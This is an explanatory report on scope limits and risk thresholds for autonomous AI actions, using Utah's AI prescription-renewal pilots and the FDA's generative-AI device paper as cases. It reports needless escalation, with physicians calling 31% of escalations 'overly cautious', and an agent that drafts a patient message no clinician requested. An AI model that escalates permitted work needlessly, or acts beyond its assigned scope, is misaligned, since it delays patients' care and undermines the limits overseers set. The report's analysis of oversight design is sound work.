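# Setting Risk Thresholds and Scope Limits for Autonomous AI Actions

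## What limits on an autonomous AI system are made of

AI systems now send messages, change records, place orders and run code, often without a person approving each step. Someone therefore has to decide in advance which steps a system may take, how much risk it may run before it must stop or ask, and who may change those limits. Hospitals, airlines and banks have long set such limits for employees and simpler machines. Medicine is a useful example because regulators publish the limits and doctors debate them publicly. In the US state of Utah, a pilot programme that began in January 2026 uses an AI system from Doctronic to renew prescriptions, and the contract and early results are public.

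### One request from start to finish

Software engineers use the word "agent" for an AI system that acts. The word has many meanings, but the programmer Simon Willison defines it as a large language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots) that uses tools in a loop to reach a goal. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) uses nearly the same definition. A tool is any ordinary software the model can run, such as a database search or an email program. In a tool call, the model writes a request in a fixed format, the software carries it out, and the result comes back to the model, which then chooses its next step.

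*Clinical Artificial Intelligence Agents in Nephrology* (Thongprayoon, Pesce and Cheungpasitporn, 2026) distinguishes medical agents from predictive models, which give a probability at one moment and leave the rest to the clinician. An agent can "execute or propose actions within permitted scopes". If it only proposes a prescription, a doctor still has to act on it, whereas sending the prescription is itself an action. The hospital guide *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* (2026) places the important safety boundary between suggesting a course of action and carrying it out. An autonomous action is therefore a step that has effects outside the AI system and that the system takes without a person approving that particular step.

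Suppose a patient in Utah is running out of blood-pressure tablets and has no refills left. Under Doctronic's proposal, part of the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), she opens an account and proves her identity through an outside verification service. She then photographs the pill bottle or an old label, and image-recognition software reads the drug, the dose and the name. If the software cannot read the label, or the name is not hers, she gets a message that the system cannot help, with an address for technical support.

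If the names match, the system makes a tool call to query Surescripts, a US network that holds records of dispensed prescriptions. If the query finds a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule, the system sends the case to a provider licensed in Utah. Otherwise it takes a medical history covering eight topics: the exact drug and dose, the condition it treats, whether it is working, side effects, interactions with other medicines, recent changes in health (including laboratory tests), allergies, and symptoms. It compares the answers with clinical guidelines, then either sends the pharmacy a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a physician.

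The transmission matters most of these steps, but it counts as autonomous only if no doctor signs off first, and a doctor does sign off for the first 250 patients. The pilot was still in that phase after seven months, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, so press accounts of a system that "autonomously" renewed prescriptions were premature. The refusal over an unreadable label fits the definition better, because it affects the patient and the proposal doesn't call for a doctor to review it first.

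### Scope constraints and risk thresholds

That request raises the question of whether the system may handle this kind of case, and the separate question of whether this particular case is safe enough for it to handle alone.

A scope constraint limits the kinds of actions, cases, patients, data or tools the system may deal with at all. In Utah the plainest example is the formulary, the list of medicines that the system may renew. It has about 190 entries and leaves out injectable drugs and controlled substances, which are drugs such as opioids whose supply the law restricts. The system also may not start a new prescription or change a dose. Checking these limits does not require knowing how the patient is feeling. Constraints on tools work in the same way. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* gives the example of an agent that drafts requests for insurers' approval, which has to read a patient's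 list of diagnoses but does not need to write to the medication list. The hospital can block that write access in its records software, so the limit does not depend on the agent's good behaviour.

A risk threshold is a level of estimated risk or uncertainty beyond which the system may not act alone. To apply one, a person or a program has to estimate the risk or uncertainty of each case. The estimate can be a number or something as crude as the answer to one screening question.

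Regulators can often address the same concern either by removing a task from the system's scope or by screening each case. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heart rhythm, from the formulary. For apixaban, a blood thinner, it proposed asking patients about bleeding before every refill, and any "yes" would send the case to a physician. Removal denies the service to every flecainide patient, including those for whom a renewal would have been harmless. Screening keeps the service open to apixaban patients but relies on them to notice and report signs of bleeding.

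The system can do three things with a request: act, escalate or refuse. Escalation means handing the case to a person, who then decides. Under Doctronic's proposal the results fall out roughly like this:

| What the system finds | Limit at work | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unreadable label, or a name that does not match | Scope (data it may rely on) | Refuse |
| A newer prescription with a different dose | Scope (no changes to treatment) | Escalate |
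| Answers that raise a safety concern | Risk threshold | Escalate |
| Listed drug, matching records, answers within guidelines | None reached | Act |

Whoever writes the limits therefore has to choose whether the system refuses or escalates a case outside its scope. Accounts of the pilot tend not to distinguish the two clearly. The AI did not recommend renewal for 28% of requests. TechTarget reports that it escalated these to a physician, while Fierce Healthcare reports both denials and escalations. The difference matters to the patient because a doctor may still renew an escalated prescription the same day.

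### Limits on actions and limits on models

In AI policy, "threshold" can also mean a capability threshold, the level of ability at which a model's developer must add safeguards. Developers state these thresholds in "if-then commitments". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives an example: if a model could meaningfully help a novice make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, then the developer will strengthen security, control deployment and monitor use in real time. In 2025, several developers announced that new models had set off early-warning alerts, or that they could not rule out that the models had crossed a threshold.

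Developers test for a capability threshold by examining the model, while a limit on actions applies each time the system proposes an action, which may be thousands of times a day in a busy service. A model far below every capability threshold can still renew a prescription at the wrong dose. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* treats autonomy as a property that designers can set independently of capability, so even a very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before each action.

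For a study of agents' individual actions, Anthropic sampled 998,481 tool calls made by its customers' software and had its own model, Claude, classify them. About 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, 73% appeared to have some human involvement, and only 0.8% looked irreversible. These figures are reassuring, but the researchers saw each call in isolation and could not reconstruct the sequences. Limits on single actions have the same weakness, because ten steps that are each permissible can add up to something nobody would have permitted. Human involvement was also lower on harder work, at 67% of calls on the most complex tasks against 87% on the simplest. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. If so, written limits matter most on long tasks, where people are least likely to approve each step.

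### The older practice: standing orders and emergency refills

Medical standing orders already use this structure. A doctor signs written instructions in advance, and a nurse may then, for example, vaccinate any adult who meets the listed conditions without a new order for each one. The nurse calls the doctor about any case the instructions don't cover.

Pharmacists have similar powers. Utah's rules let a pharmacist dispense an emergency refill without the prescriber's authorization if the medicine is not a controlled substance, the patient currently uses it and the pharmacy has it on file. The pharmacist may supply 30 days' worth or the quantity last dispensed. Most US states allow similar refills when the pharmacist has tried in good faith to reach the prescriber and failed, though Arizona and Oklahoma allow them only in declared emergencies. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy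 cites these rules as a precedent for renewing prescriptions on limited information.

Utah's emergency rule is a good precedent for the form of the limits. It consists almost entirely of scope constraints: a class of drug, a class of patient and a cap on quantity. It contains no risk threshold because the pharmacist supplies one. The pharmacist can talk to the patient across the counter, knows what the pharmacy has dispensed before and may remember the person. The Office concedes that a text conversation with an AI system does not reproduce this, and that missing information matters most in long-term illness, which is what the pilot deals with. Michelle Mello adds in *Utah's Experiment with AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* that dispensing a refill is legally different from renewing a prescription, which pharmacists generally may not do. The emergency rule covers patients until their next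 contact with a prescriber, a contact that Doctronic's system replaces.

Utah law gave software no such authority, so the state used a regulatory mitigation agreement, a contract that suspends enforcement of named laws for a company during a monitored trial. This is a form of regulatory sandbox, in which a regulator lets firms test a product under supervision with some rules relaxed. The Utah Department of Commerce presents the 12-month trials as a way to gather evidence before changing the law permanently. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) lists four such pilots in medicine as of October 2026.

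Two other bodies have a stake in these limits. Utah's medical licensing board, which oversees who may practise as a doctor in the state, heard of the Doctronic agreement only after the system had gone live. Eleven of its 14 members signed a letter of protest, and the Utah Department of Commerce replied in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medicines and medical devices nationally, including some software. Its *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, open for comment until October 2026, is a discussion paper and sets no rules.

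### What goes wrong when software reads the limits

Replacing the pharmacist with software raises three problems. The requirements were written for human readers, nobody can foresee every case, and any threshold protects some patients but leaves others worse off.

Doctronic's proposal has the system refer a case to a physician when "clinical complexity exceeds predetermined safety thresholds", but gives no thresholds. A doctor can interpret that phrase, but somebody has to turn it into a machine-checkable rule before a program can use it. Such a rule is exact enough for a program to decide from the available data whether an action complies, and it consists of predicates, which are single yes-or-no tests. The Office came closer with chlorthalidone, a blood-pressure drug, for which it proposed requiring a basic metabolic panel (a routine blood test) on file "within 30 days of the first refill".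 A program can compare two dates, but the phrase doesn't specify whether the test must come in the 30 days before the refill or can come in the 30 days after it. A doctor would probably infer "before" from the purpose of the test, while a programmer has to specify it in the rule. Software can enforce the rules only after these choices are made. This is called runtime enforcement, in which software checks each proposed action against the rules while the system runs, and blocks or redirects those that break them.

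Even exact rules do not cover every case. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* describes an agent with authority to sort a clinic's incoming messages that infers that a test result needs follow-up and drafts a message to the patient which no clinician requested. The agent has not malfunctioned, but nobody had thought to forbid this. Similarly, a patient taking an antidepressant might request a refill without mentioning a new diagnosis of bipolar disorder, which bears on whether the drug is still suitable. The dispensing record shows nothing unusual, and the request passes every test. Escalation is the natural fallback for cases that the rules do not cover, but it helps only if the system can detect them.

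The dispute over Utah's pilot is mostly about harm to patients. In the letter quoted in Fierce Healthcare's *Utah Medical Licensing Board urges state to shut down Doctronic*, the board argued that every refill requires clinical reassessment, and that without it patients may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The Office points to the people who go without medicine. Published estimates link failure to take prescribed medicines with about 125,000 US deaths a year, and by one count 22.1% of Utah adults have no primary care provider. The deaths figure overstates the harm the pilot could address, since it covers every reason for not taking a medicine. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle attributes only about 30% of the problem to friction in getting a prescription, and he includes being unable to afford the drug. Both harms are real, but they fall on different people, because a stricter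 threshold prevents mistaken renewals for some patients and delays safe ones for others.

Two measures of this are concordance, the share of cases in which a reviewing clinician agrees with the AI system's decision, and the share of escalations that the reviewer judges needless. In the pilot's early results, physicians agreed with 91% of the AI's recommendations to renew and called 31% of the clinical escalations "overly cautious". For every 100 requests, the AI recommended 72 renewals, and the first reviewer wanted more information on six or seven of them. Up to 28 requests were clinical escalations, of which perhaps nine were needless. These figures are rough because the sample was small and Doctronic's own physicians did the reviewing.

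People also read them in opposite ways. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, the slides that officials showed the medical board, lists "overcaution, which is good" among the early findings. Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's other co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more. Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026) write in *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* that the clinical value of a diagnostic system depends on its operating threshold and on the consequences of its false positives and false negatives. A rate of needless escalation measures how often one kind of error occurs. Whether nine in 100 is too many depends on what happens to those nine patients while they wait, and on how many bad renewals a looser threshold would let through.

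## Deciding which actions an AI system may take alone

A prescription renewal system can send the wrong dose, delay a safe refill or give a patient bad advice, and no single limit suits all of these errors. Whoever sets the limits therefore starts by listing every action the system's tools allow, including those its designers didn't intend. For example, an agent connected to a clinic's calendar to book visits can often delete them too.

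### Splitting and ranking the actions

Many entries on such a list contain several decisions. To renew a prescription, Doctronic's system decides whether the account holder is the patient, whether the label shows her current prescription, whether the drug still suits her, how many days to supply, and whether to send the order. A person could approve any of these separately. The number of days matters because, compared with a 30-day supply, a 90-day supply triples the time before anyone has to consider the prescription again.

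*A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a common way of dividing a medical decision into recommendation, authorization and execution. An agent might recommend a prescription renewal, a doctor might authorize it, and the agent might then transmit it. But dividing decisions this way can miss the risks of combined actions. Postponing a check-up by three months is usually fine, and so is a 90-day renewal, but together they can leave a patient on the same tablets for months without an examination. The list should include such combinations where staff can foresee them.

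The next step is to rank the actions, mainly by how severe an error would be, whether anyone could reverse it, how likely someone is to notice it in time, and whether a person approves the action first. A pharmacy can cancel a mistaken renewal until the patient collects the tablets, but only if someone notices the mistake before then. The pharmacist might well catch a tenfold overdose but is much less likely to know that last week's kidney test showed the usual dose is now unsafe for the patient.

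Severity, reversibility and detection depend on the action and its surroundings, but the people setting the limits can choose whether to require human approval. It makes sense to rate the action as if it would happen without approval, and then decide whether to require it.

In failure mode and effects analysis, engineers rate each possible failure from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, then multiply the three numbers. If two errors are equally likely, a deadly one that is easy to spot (10 × 2) gets the same score as a trivial one that almost nobody would spot (2 × 10). The combined score is therefore a poor basis for letting an AI system act without human approval. It is safer to require approval for any action with a very high severity rating, whatever its other ratings, although people will then have to review more cases.

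### The FDA's two axes

The FDA's discussion paper of August 2026 offers a simpler ranking for medical devices that use generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or other content. It has two axes. The horizontal axis covers what the software does and how independently it does it. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) lists the four positions along it:

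| Level of activity | Example |
|---|---|
| Informational, non-directive | A score for the risk of a future heart problem |
| Informational, action-directing | Strongly worded advice to seek emergency care |
| Action-taking, supervised by a health professional | Prescribing a drug under a clinician's supervision |
| Action-taking, fully autonomous | Prescribing a drug with no clinician supervising |

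The vertical axis measures the harm that could follow if someone relied on a wrong output, from limited to severe. Risk rises from the lower left of the grid to the upper right. Doctronic's system would count as supervised action-taking while doctors sign off on every renewal, and as fully autonomous if they stopped, even with the same software.

The FDA's examples show how much the vertical axis matters. According to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), advice to use hydrocortisone cream for poison ivy sits low on the grid. Advice on whether chest pain needs an emergency visit sits high, even though the software only gives information. So does advice on adjusting basal insulin, the long-acting insulin that many people with diabetes take. Among autonomous actions, prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat ranks below starting orders for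 a clot-dissolving drug in a stroke.

These comparisons are easy because each pair differs mainly on one axis. Insulin advice and an automatic strep prescription differ on both, since the advice has worse possible consequences and the prescription involves more independence. The grid doesn't show which is riskier, so someone has to decide how much weight to give each axis.

Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, suggests a way to read the grid that would help. She compares it to ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, which considers the probability of harm and its severity. On her reading, oversight decreases as software becomes more autonomous, so a wrong output is more likely to cause harm. This is sensible as far as it goes, but the probability of harm has two parts:

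probability of harm = probability of an error × probability that nobody catches it

The activity axis tracks only the chance of catching an error. Suppose one system errs in 1 case in 1,000 and nobody checks it, while another errs in 1 case in 50 and a clinician catches nine out of ten errors. With the second system, two errors per 1,000 cases get past the clinician, twice as many as the unsupervised system makes. A system's position on the grid therefore can't show that it is safe to leave alone unless we also know how often it is wrong. The FDA would assess that separately, through a competency-based evaluation modelled on how doctors qualify.

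According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA also does not specify how much scrutiny each region of the grid would bring, or how the grid relates to its existing device Classes I, II and III (low, moderate and high risk). A hospital could therefore use the grid to rank actions, but would still have to decide for itself when to require human approval.

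### Conversations, patients and agents

The boundary between informing and directing is hard to draw in a conversation. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) explains that the FDA treats the two as ends of a continuum. An output becomes more directive as it becomes more specific, personal or action-oriented, even if it avoids words like "should". Adding "talk to your doctor" may not make it less directive. A chat can also drift from general facts about statins (drugs that lower cholesterol) to advice to stop taking them. The FDA is therefore considering whether to assess realistic conversations as a whole.

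It is also considering whether to place software that patients use directly higher on the consequences axis, because patients may not recognize a wrong answer. It may do the same for diagnostic tests and measurements, which users often can't verify themselves.

The concern is reasonable, but it doesn't fit well on the consequences axis. An insulin overdose caused by bad advice does the same harm whether the patient or a doctor acted on the advice, but a doctor is more likely to catch the mistake first. A hospital that records this difference as severity may overlook the obvious remedy of having a pharmacist or nurse check the output. In its policy on clinical decision support, the FDA already considers whether a health professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled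 Medical Devices* (2026).

The FDA counts both missed and excessive referrals as errors in tools that decide when to refer a patient. A missed referral can delay care that the patient needs. Referring too often leads to unnecessary care, anxiety and, over time, less trust, so a system that sends everybody to a doctor is not safe by default.

The FDA asks separate questions about AI agents but offers no separate framework for them. Many agents may fall outside device law altogether, such as those for care coordination, clinical documentation and patient outreach, according to Hall Render. An agent is more likely to count as a device if it controls another device or takes clinically significant action, and the FDA asks how chains of related actions should then affect oversight. Reversibility has no axis of its own, but Innolitics reports that one proposed test for agents covers human checkpoints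 before irreversible actions.

The approaches in the FDA's paper are not policy, and the agency leaves open whether they fit within existing law. Guidance may also be slow. Covington notes that the agency published a discussion paper on AI-enabled devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, and that key guidance documents followed years later.

### What the comments asked for

The FDA received more than 500 comments on the paper, according to *GenAI*, an article from the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society (RAPS). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business federation whose members include device makers and AI developers, supports the two axes but wants several refinements.

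The Chamber's most useful request is for objective criteria and worked examples, because at present two companies could classify similar products differently. For example, a message that reads "your blood pressure tablets run out on Friday, tap here to renew" is a reminder, but it also directs the patient to act, and the FDA's warning about disclaimers doesn't help classify it. The Chamber also wants the criteria to count harm from both over-escalation and under-escalation.

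The Chamber also worries about sharp category lines. If a small difference in how a product is described brings a large difference in regulation, companies may design their products around the boundary instead of the risk. For example, a firm could gain the "supervised" label by having a doctor click through hundreds of approvals an hour. The Chamber wants requirements to rise gradually with risk, and it does not want the grid to become an unofficial new classification system.

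A gradual scale works well for setting how much evidence a company must supply, but less well for permission to act, because either a person approves a given prescription renewal or the AI system issues it alone. A hospital can reduce the difference between the two by limiting unapproved renewals to 30 days or having doctors review a sample afterwards, but it can't eliminate it.

The Chamber disagrees with the direction the FDA is considering, arguing that software should not count as riskier merely because a patient uses it. A tool that collects information for a future visit differs from one that recommends changing a medicine today, and the Chamber would look at the whole path from output to clinical action, including any human reviewer and that person's qualifications. This approach is better than a blanket presumption, but a system like Doctronic's would still count as risky under it.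 Once doctors stop signing off first, the system's decisions would reach the pharmacy without review by a clinician.

Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that groups representing doctors and hospitals instead want technology companies to be responsible for the devices' safety and performance, since the makers are best placed to evaluate them. Their argument is about accountability, but it also casts some doubt on the "supervised" position, because if clinicians are poorly placed to evaluate a tool, they may catch fewer errors than the label suggests. The American Medical Association (AMA) called more generally for risk-based oversight.

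The government's public statements have been general. A spokesperson for the US health department told MedTech Dive that the paper would inform future guidance. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reported in early November that the FDA planned to develop a policy. Neither statement addresses the Chamber's proposals.

### Sorting by task or by institution

Xu and colleagues sort medical agents by the kind of work they do. Tier R0 is administrative and operational work, R1 is information for patients, R2 is support for clinical decisions, and R3 is direct intervention or time-critical action. They rate autonomy on a separate scale. At A0 the agent only suggests, at A1 it drafts for a person to sign off, at A2 it acts through gates such as rule checks and authorization for sensitive steps, and at A3 it completes tasks without approval at each step.

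The tiers are quick to apply, since a manager can usually tell administrative work from treatment without estimating any harm. But without that estimate, a risky action can end up in a low tier. For example, advice to a patient about adjusting insulin seems to belong in R1, the second-lowest tier, while the FDA places it high on its grid.

The survey also pairs the two scales in a puzzling way. It recommends controls for A3 only at R2 and R3, the most dangerous tiers, and for A2 only from R1 up. Taken literally, this leaves no controls for an administrative agent that acts, even though the survey gives A2 as the typical level for hospital automation. Xu and colleagues probably meant to show where strong controls are needed rather than where autonomy is welcome. For A3, they recommend restricting the agent to predefined tasks, monitoring it in real time with an immediate stop, and logging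 every action.

None of the nine fields of application in the survey has A3 as its typical level. Xu and colleagues also found that people consistently kept the power to approve high-risk or irreversible actions. Most of the systems, however, have never been used to treat patients. Of the 223 studies, 103 relied mainly on benchmark tests and 38 on simulations, with only six pilot deployments and six prospective studies in live clinical settings. The apparent consensus therefore shows what researchers consider prudent, but gives little evidence about what would happen without the approvals.

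Stanford University starts from its own exposure. Stanford's *Know Your Risks* divides AI systems into low, moderate and high risk according to their data, their tools and the reversibility of their actions. A read-only search tool is low risk. A system is high risk if, for example, it makes tool calls that affect protected health information or takes actions that are hard to reverse. The university also puts each system into one of three categories by where it acts and whom it reaches:

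- An individual agent assists one person under that person's login, and its main risk is leaking data.
- An internal workflow agent acts on the university's own systems, often with elevated privileges, so one mistake can repeat at scale.
- An external-facing agent deals with outsiders such as patients and applicants, and its main risks are reputational, legal and regulatory.

A practical way to decide what an agent may do alone is to list the actions that need human approval. These include communicating externally, spending money, deleting data, changing permissions and updating a system of record, which is an official database such as a hospital's patient records. Software can recognize most of these actions from the tool call. However, the same rule covers minor and serious changes, so correcting a patient's phone number needs approval just as changing a diagnosis does.

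### Six actions under two schemes

The table below illustrates the differences with six actions. The agent drafts the message for staff to send and carries out the other five without approval. The placements are judgements, since neither the FDA nor Xu and colleagues classify these actions.

| Action | FDA grid | Survey tier |
|---|---|---|
| Booking a visit | Probably not a device; otherwise autonomous, limited consequences | R0 |
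| Drafting a message to a patient | Informational; consequences depend on the content | R1 |
| Renewing a statin | Autonomous, fairly limited consequences | R3 |
| Renewing an anticoagulant | Autonomous, severe consequences | R3 |
| Changing a dose | Autonomous; consequences depend on the drug, often severe | R3 |
| Submitting an insurance claim | Probably not a device | R0 |

The FDA grid and the survey differ most clearly on the two renewals. A mistaken statin renewal, or a short gap in treatment, usually does little immediate harm. An anticoagulant, or blood thinner, can cause serious bleeding if the patient should no longer be taking it, and a gap can lead to a stroke. The grid separates the drugs by consequence, while the survey puts both in R3 because each renewal is a direct intervention. One could argue that a routine renewal belongs in R2, but both drugs would still share a tier.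 The grid is the better guide here because a hospital that relied on the tiers would either burden statin patients with precautions meant for anticoagulants or give anticoagulant patients too little protection.

The schemes also differ in how they classify messages. A draft confirming an appointment and a draft telling a patient to double her insulin tonight both fall in R1, but they are at opposite ends of the FDA's consequences axis. A limit that permits "drafting messages" should therefore specify which subjects the messages may cover, particularly if staff approve them quickly.

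Both schemes rank a dose change as risky for most drugs, but neither accounts for the fact that it is a new choice, while a renewal repeats one that a clinician has already made for this patient. That is a good reason to treat the two differently even for a mild drug, and Doctronic's system is not allowed to change doses at all.

The insurance claim shows the limits of ranking by harm to patients. A wrong billing code may injure nobody, so the claim falls in R0 and probably outside the FDA's remit. But the error could cost an insurer money or expose the hospital to an accusation of fraud, and an agent could repeat it across thousands of claims before anyone noticed. Stanford's list would require approval because a claim is an external communication.

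Booking a visit can include deciding how soon the patient needs to be seen, so Stanford's rule on updating systems of record may not be excessive for it, even though booking looks like the safest of the six. If a man with chest pain asks for an appointment and the agent offers him one in three weeks, it has made a time-critical clinical decision as part of an administrative task. The agent can safely choose the slot by itself only if someone else has judged the urgency, or if it must escalate any request that mentions symptoms.

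## How the scope was written in Utah's prescription-renewal agreements

Once a regulator or hospital has decided what an AI system may do alone, someone has to write a specification precise enough for engineers to build the system and for others to test it. Utah's contract with Doctronic has to serve as that specification, although nobody drafted it for that purpose. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, the state's licensing division and Doctronic signed the contract in October 2025. The state announced the pilot on 6 January 2026, according to Sheppard Mullin's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery*.

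The contract has three schedules. Schedule A lists the laws the state will not enforce, Schedule B is Doctronic's own application to the programme, and Schedule C is the formulary. Nearly all the safety rules are in Schedule B, which the contract makes binding. Doctronic wrote it to persuade the state, so it contains both exact commitments and claims to have built the "world's best artificial intelligence health assistant".

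### The limits, from the legal permission to the patient's answers

The outermost limit is the legal permission, which covers only renewals that follow Schedule B. For those renewals, the licensing division agreed not to enforce certain laws. If the system started a new prescription, the usual penalties would apply even if the contract had never mentioned new prescriptions.

Within that limit, the system may only renew listed medicines, for 30, 60 or 90 days, without changing the treatment. Schedule B also allows only "a limited number" of renewals before the patient must see a clinician, but doesn't specify the number. With 90-day supplies, a limit of two renewals would mean six months without a visit, and four would mean about a year.

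Other clauses limit the evidence the system may rely on. The outside verification service must meet IAL2, a US government standard for proving who someone is. The name on the photographed label must match the patient's, and the Surescripts dispensing records must not contain a newer prescription. The patient's word is therefore not enough to establish her identity, drug or dose.

For most of the medical history, however, the system relies on the patient's word. A program can confirm that the conversation covered all eight topics, but Schedule B gives no standard for judging the answers. One topic is whether the drug is working. For lisinopril, a blood-pressure drug, the obvious way to tell is a blood-pressure reading. David Nau, a professor of pharmacy, points out in Drug Topics' *Utah Launches Pilot Program for AI Chatbot to Renew Prescriptions* (2026) that a pharmacist can take a reading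 but Doctronic's system can't. The system could ask for one taken at home, but Schedule B doesn't require it to.

This vagueness makes it hard to establish whether the company has met its legal duty to refer patients. Utah's telehealth law requires providers to document a patient's history and to refer patients when medically necessary. Schedule A treats the system as meeting the documentation duty if it follows the workflow in Schedule B, and the referral duty if it follows the escalation protocols there.

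### Who can send a case to a doctor

The agreement lets three parties escalate a case:

- The patient can ask for a human physician at any point. According to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, she doesn't have to give a reason.
- The pharmacist can escalate any renewal that raises a clinical concern. Doctronic must label its renewals as coming from an AI system.
- The system must escalate if it finds a newer prescription, conflicting information or signs of a complication from the medicine. It must also escalate cases that fall outside established guidelines, raise safety concerns or are too clinically complex.

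The patient's request is the simplest trigger, but a patient who just wants her tablets has little reason to make one. The pharmacist can catch an error that the patient and the system both missed, but only after the order arrives.

### Which clauses a program can check

Some of these clauses are ready for a programmer to use, some need more data or a definition, and others only restate the problem.

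| Clause | What a program still needs | Can a program check it? |
|---|---|---|
| The medicine is on the formulary | Nothing further | Yes, as written |
| The supply is for 30, 60 or 90 days | Nothing further | Yes, as written |
| The patient asks for a physician through a button | Nothing further | Yes, as written |
| No newer prescription exists | Dispensing records and a definition of "newer" | Once supplied |
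| The name on the label matches | A rule for nicknames and changed surnames | Once supplied |
| The drug is not a controlled substance | A choice of official list | Once supplied |
| The patient has renewals left | A number for each medicine | Once supplied |
| The case is within established guidelines | Named guidelines, with their conditions written out | Once supplied |
| The case raises no "safety concerns" | A list of the concerns | No, restates the problem |
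| Complexity is below "predetermined safety thresholds" | The thresholds and a way to measure complexity | No, restates the problem |

The check for a newer prescription needs a rule for deciding whether a later prescription replaces an earlier one, because doctors sometimes prescribe two strengths of one drug for a patient to take together. In its May memo, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy also warned that a hospital or specialist may have stopped a drug while the old prescription still looks active in the dispensing data. Stopping a drug usually produces no new prescription, so the check can catch a changed dose but will often miss a treatment that a doctor has ended, which may be the more dangerous mistake. The system then depends on the patient to say that the drug was stopped.

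Later official statements don't supply the missing thresholds for complexity. In April 2026 the Utah Department of Commerce assured the medical board that the system escalates any case that "presents clinical complexity", but again didn't define the term. The state's *Frequently Asked Questions* refers to "agreed thresholds" without giving them.

There is a reasonable case for keeping such a clause as a catch-all, but it isn't a testable limit. If the system renewed a drug for an 80-year-old who takes nine others, nobody could tell from the text whether it had broken the rule.

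### Legion's narrower agreement

Utah signed a second renewal agreement in March 2026 with Legion Health, a psychiatry clinic that uses AI. TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* (2026) names 13 medicines on the formulary, mostly antidepressants such as sertraline and fluoxetine. The agreement excludes controlled substances, benzodiazepines (a class of sedatives), sleeping pills, antipsychotics, lithium and valproate. It also excludes any medicine that needs new laboratory work or heart monitoring for safe renewal.

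Legion's agreement restricts patients as well as drugs. Patients must be stable, have an existing treatment plan with a psychiatrist, and have had no psychiatric hospitalization in the past year, according to PYMNTS's *Legion Health AI Cleared to Provide Faster Refills for Utah Patients*. Doctronic's agreement has no comparable conditions. The hospitalization rule sets an exact period, but a program can apply it only with hospital records or the patient's own answer.

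The agreement also contains hard stops, conditions that end the automated process regardless of what else the system has found. The Utah Office of AI Policy lists suicidality, signs of mania, pregnancy, severe adverse effects and a patient's request for human review. TechRepublic also lists worsening symptoms and mismatches in identity or prescription. Doctronic's system turns a patient away if her name doesn't match the label, while Legion's must refer a mismatch to a person.

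Some of these stops are harder to detect than others. The system can ask directly about pregnancy and suicidal thoughts, but some patients will hide suicidal thoughts or only hint at them. Mania is harder still to detect, because people in a manic episode often feel well and see nothing to report. "Severe" also needs a definition. Utah's agreement with Nolla Health, whose software treats mild acne, is more exact because it excludes patients under 18 and those who score above 3.5 on a standard severity scale. Software can easily check these limits, although the severity score may be wrong.

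Even so, Legion's list is a clear improvement on "clinical complexity", which nobody can test until someone defines it. With Legion's list, a tester can write 100 conversations in which a patient hints at suicide and count how many the system escalates.

The contrast is awkward for Utah because the two pilots cover many of the same medicines. Of the 13 that TechRepublic names, all but trazodone and mirtazapine are also on Doctronic's formulary. Yet Doctronic's agreement mentions neither suicidality nor mania. Its general clauses ought to cover a suicidal patient, and its system may well include questions about suicidal thoughts. But a patient who takes sertraline has explicit protection for these conditions only under Legion's agreement. Utah could fix this by amending Doctronic's agreement to apply Legion's hard stops to psychiatric medicines.

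Legion's agreement has its own weakness, which is how long a patient may wait for a person to respond. The state promises immediate escalation in its summary, but TechRepublic reports that urgent cases should reach a provider's queue within 24 business hours. If a business day has eight hours, that is three working days, so a case from Friday evening could reach the queue on Wednesday. That deadline is only for reaching the queue, and a clinician may take longer to read the case, but stopping a suicidal patient's renewal quickly does little good if nobody contacts her.

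### Permitted lists and prohibited lists

A formulary is a list of permitted drugs, so the system must refuse or escalate any drug that isn't on it. A prohibition lets through anything that nobody has identified as forbidden. If a new drug reaches pharmacies, or the software reads a brand name it doesn't recognize, a permitted list inconveniences the patient, who has to see a doctor, while a prohibition may let the system renew a drug that nobody has assessed.

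Permitted lists are also easier to check because the program only has to look up a name. To apply a prohibition, it needs a complete list of what the forbidden category contains, and people may disagree about that. Doctronic's formulary included Fioricet, a headache medicine that combines acetaminophen, caffeine and butalbital. Butalbital is a barbiturate, a type of sedative, and a controlled substance. However, the US Drug Enforcement Administration exempts some products in which other ingredients should deter abuse, according to its *Schedules of Controlled Substances Removal of Exemption Status for Inactive Butalbital Products* (2026). Iowa followed the federal exemption for Fioricet until 2019, according to the Iowa Board of Pharmacy's *Regulatory Update for Products Containing Butalbital*. A program that blocks controlled substances could therefore allow Fioricet under the federal list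 but block it under Iowa's.

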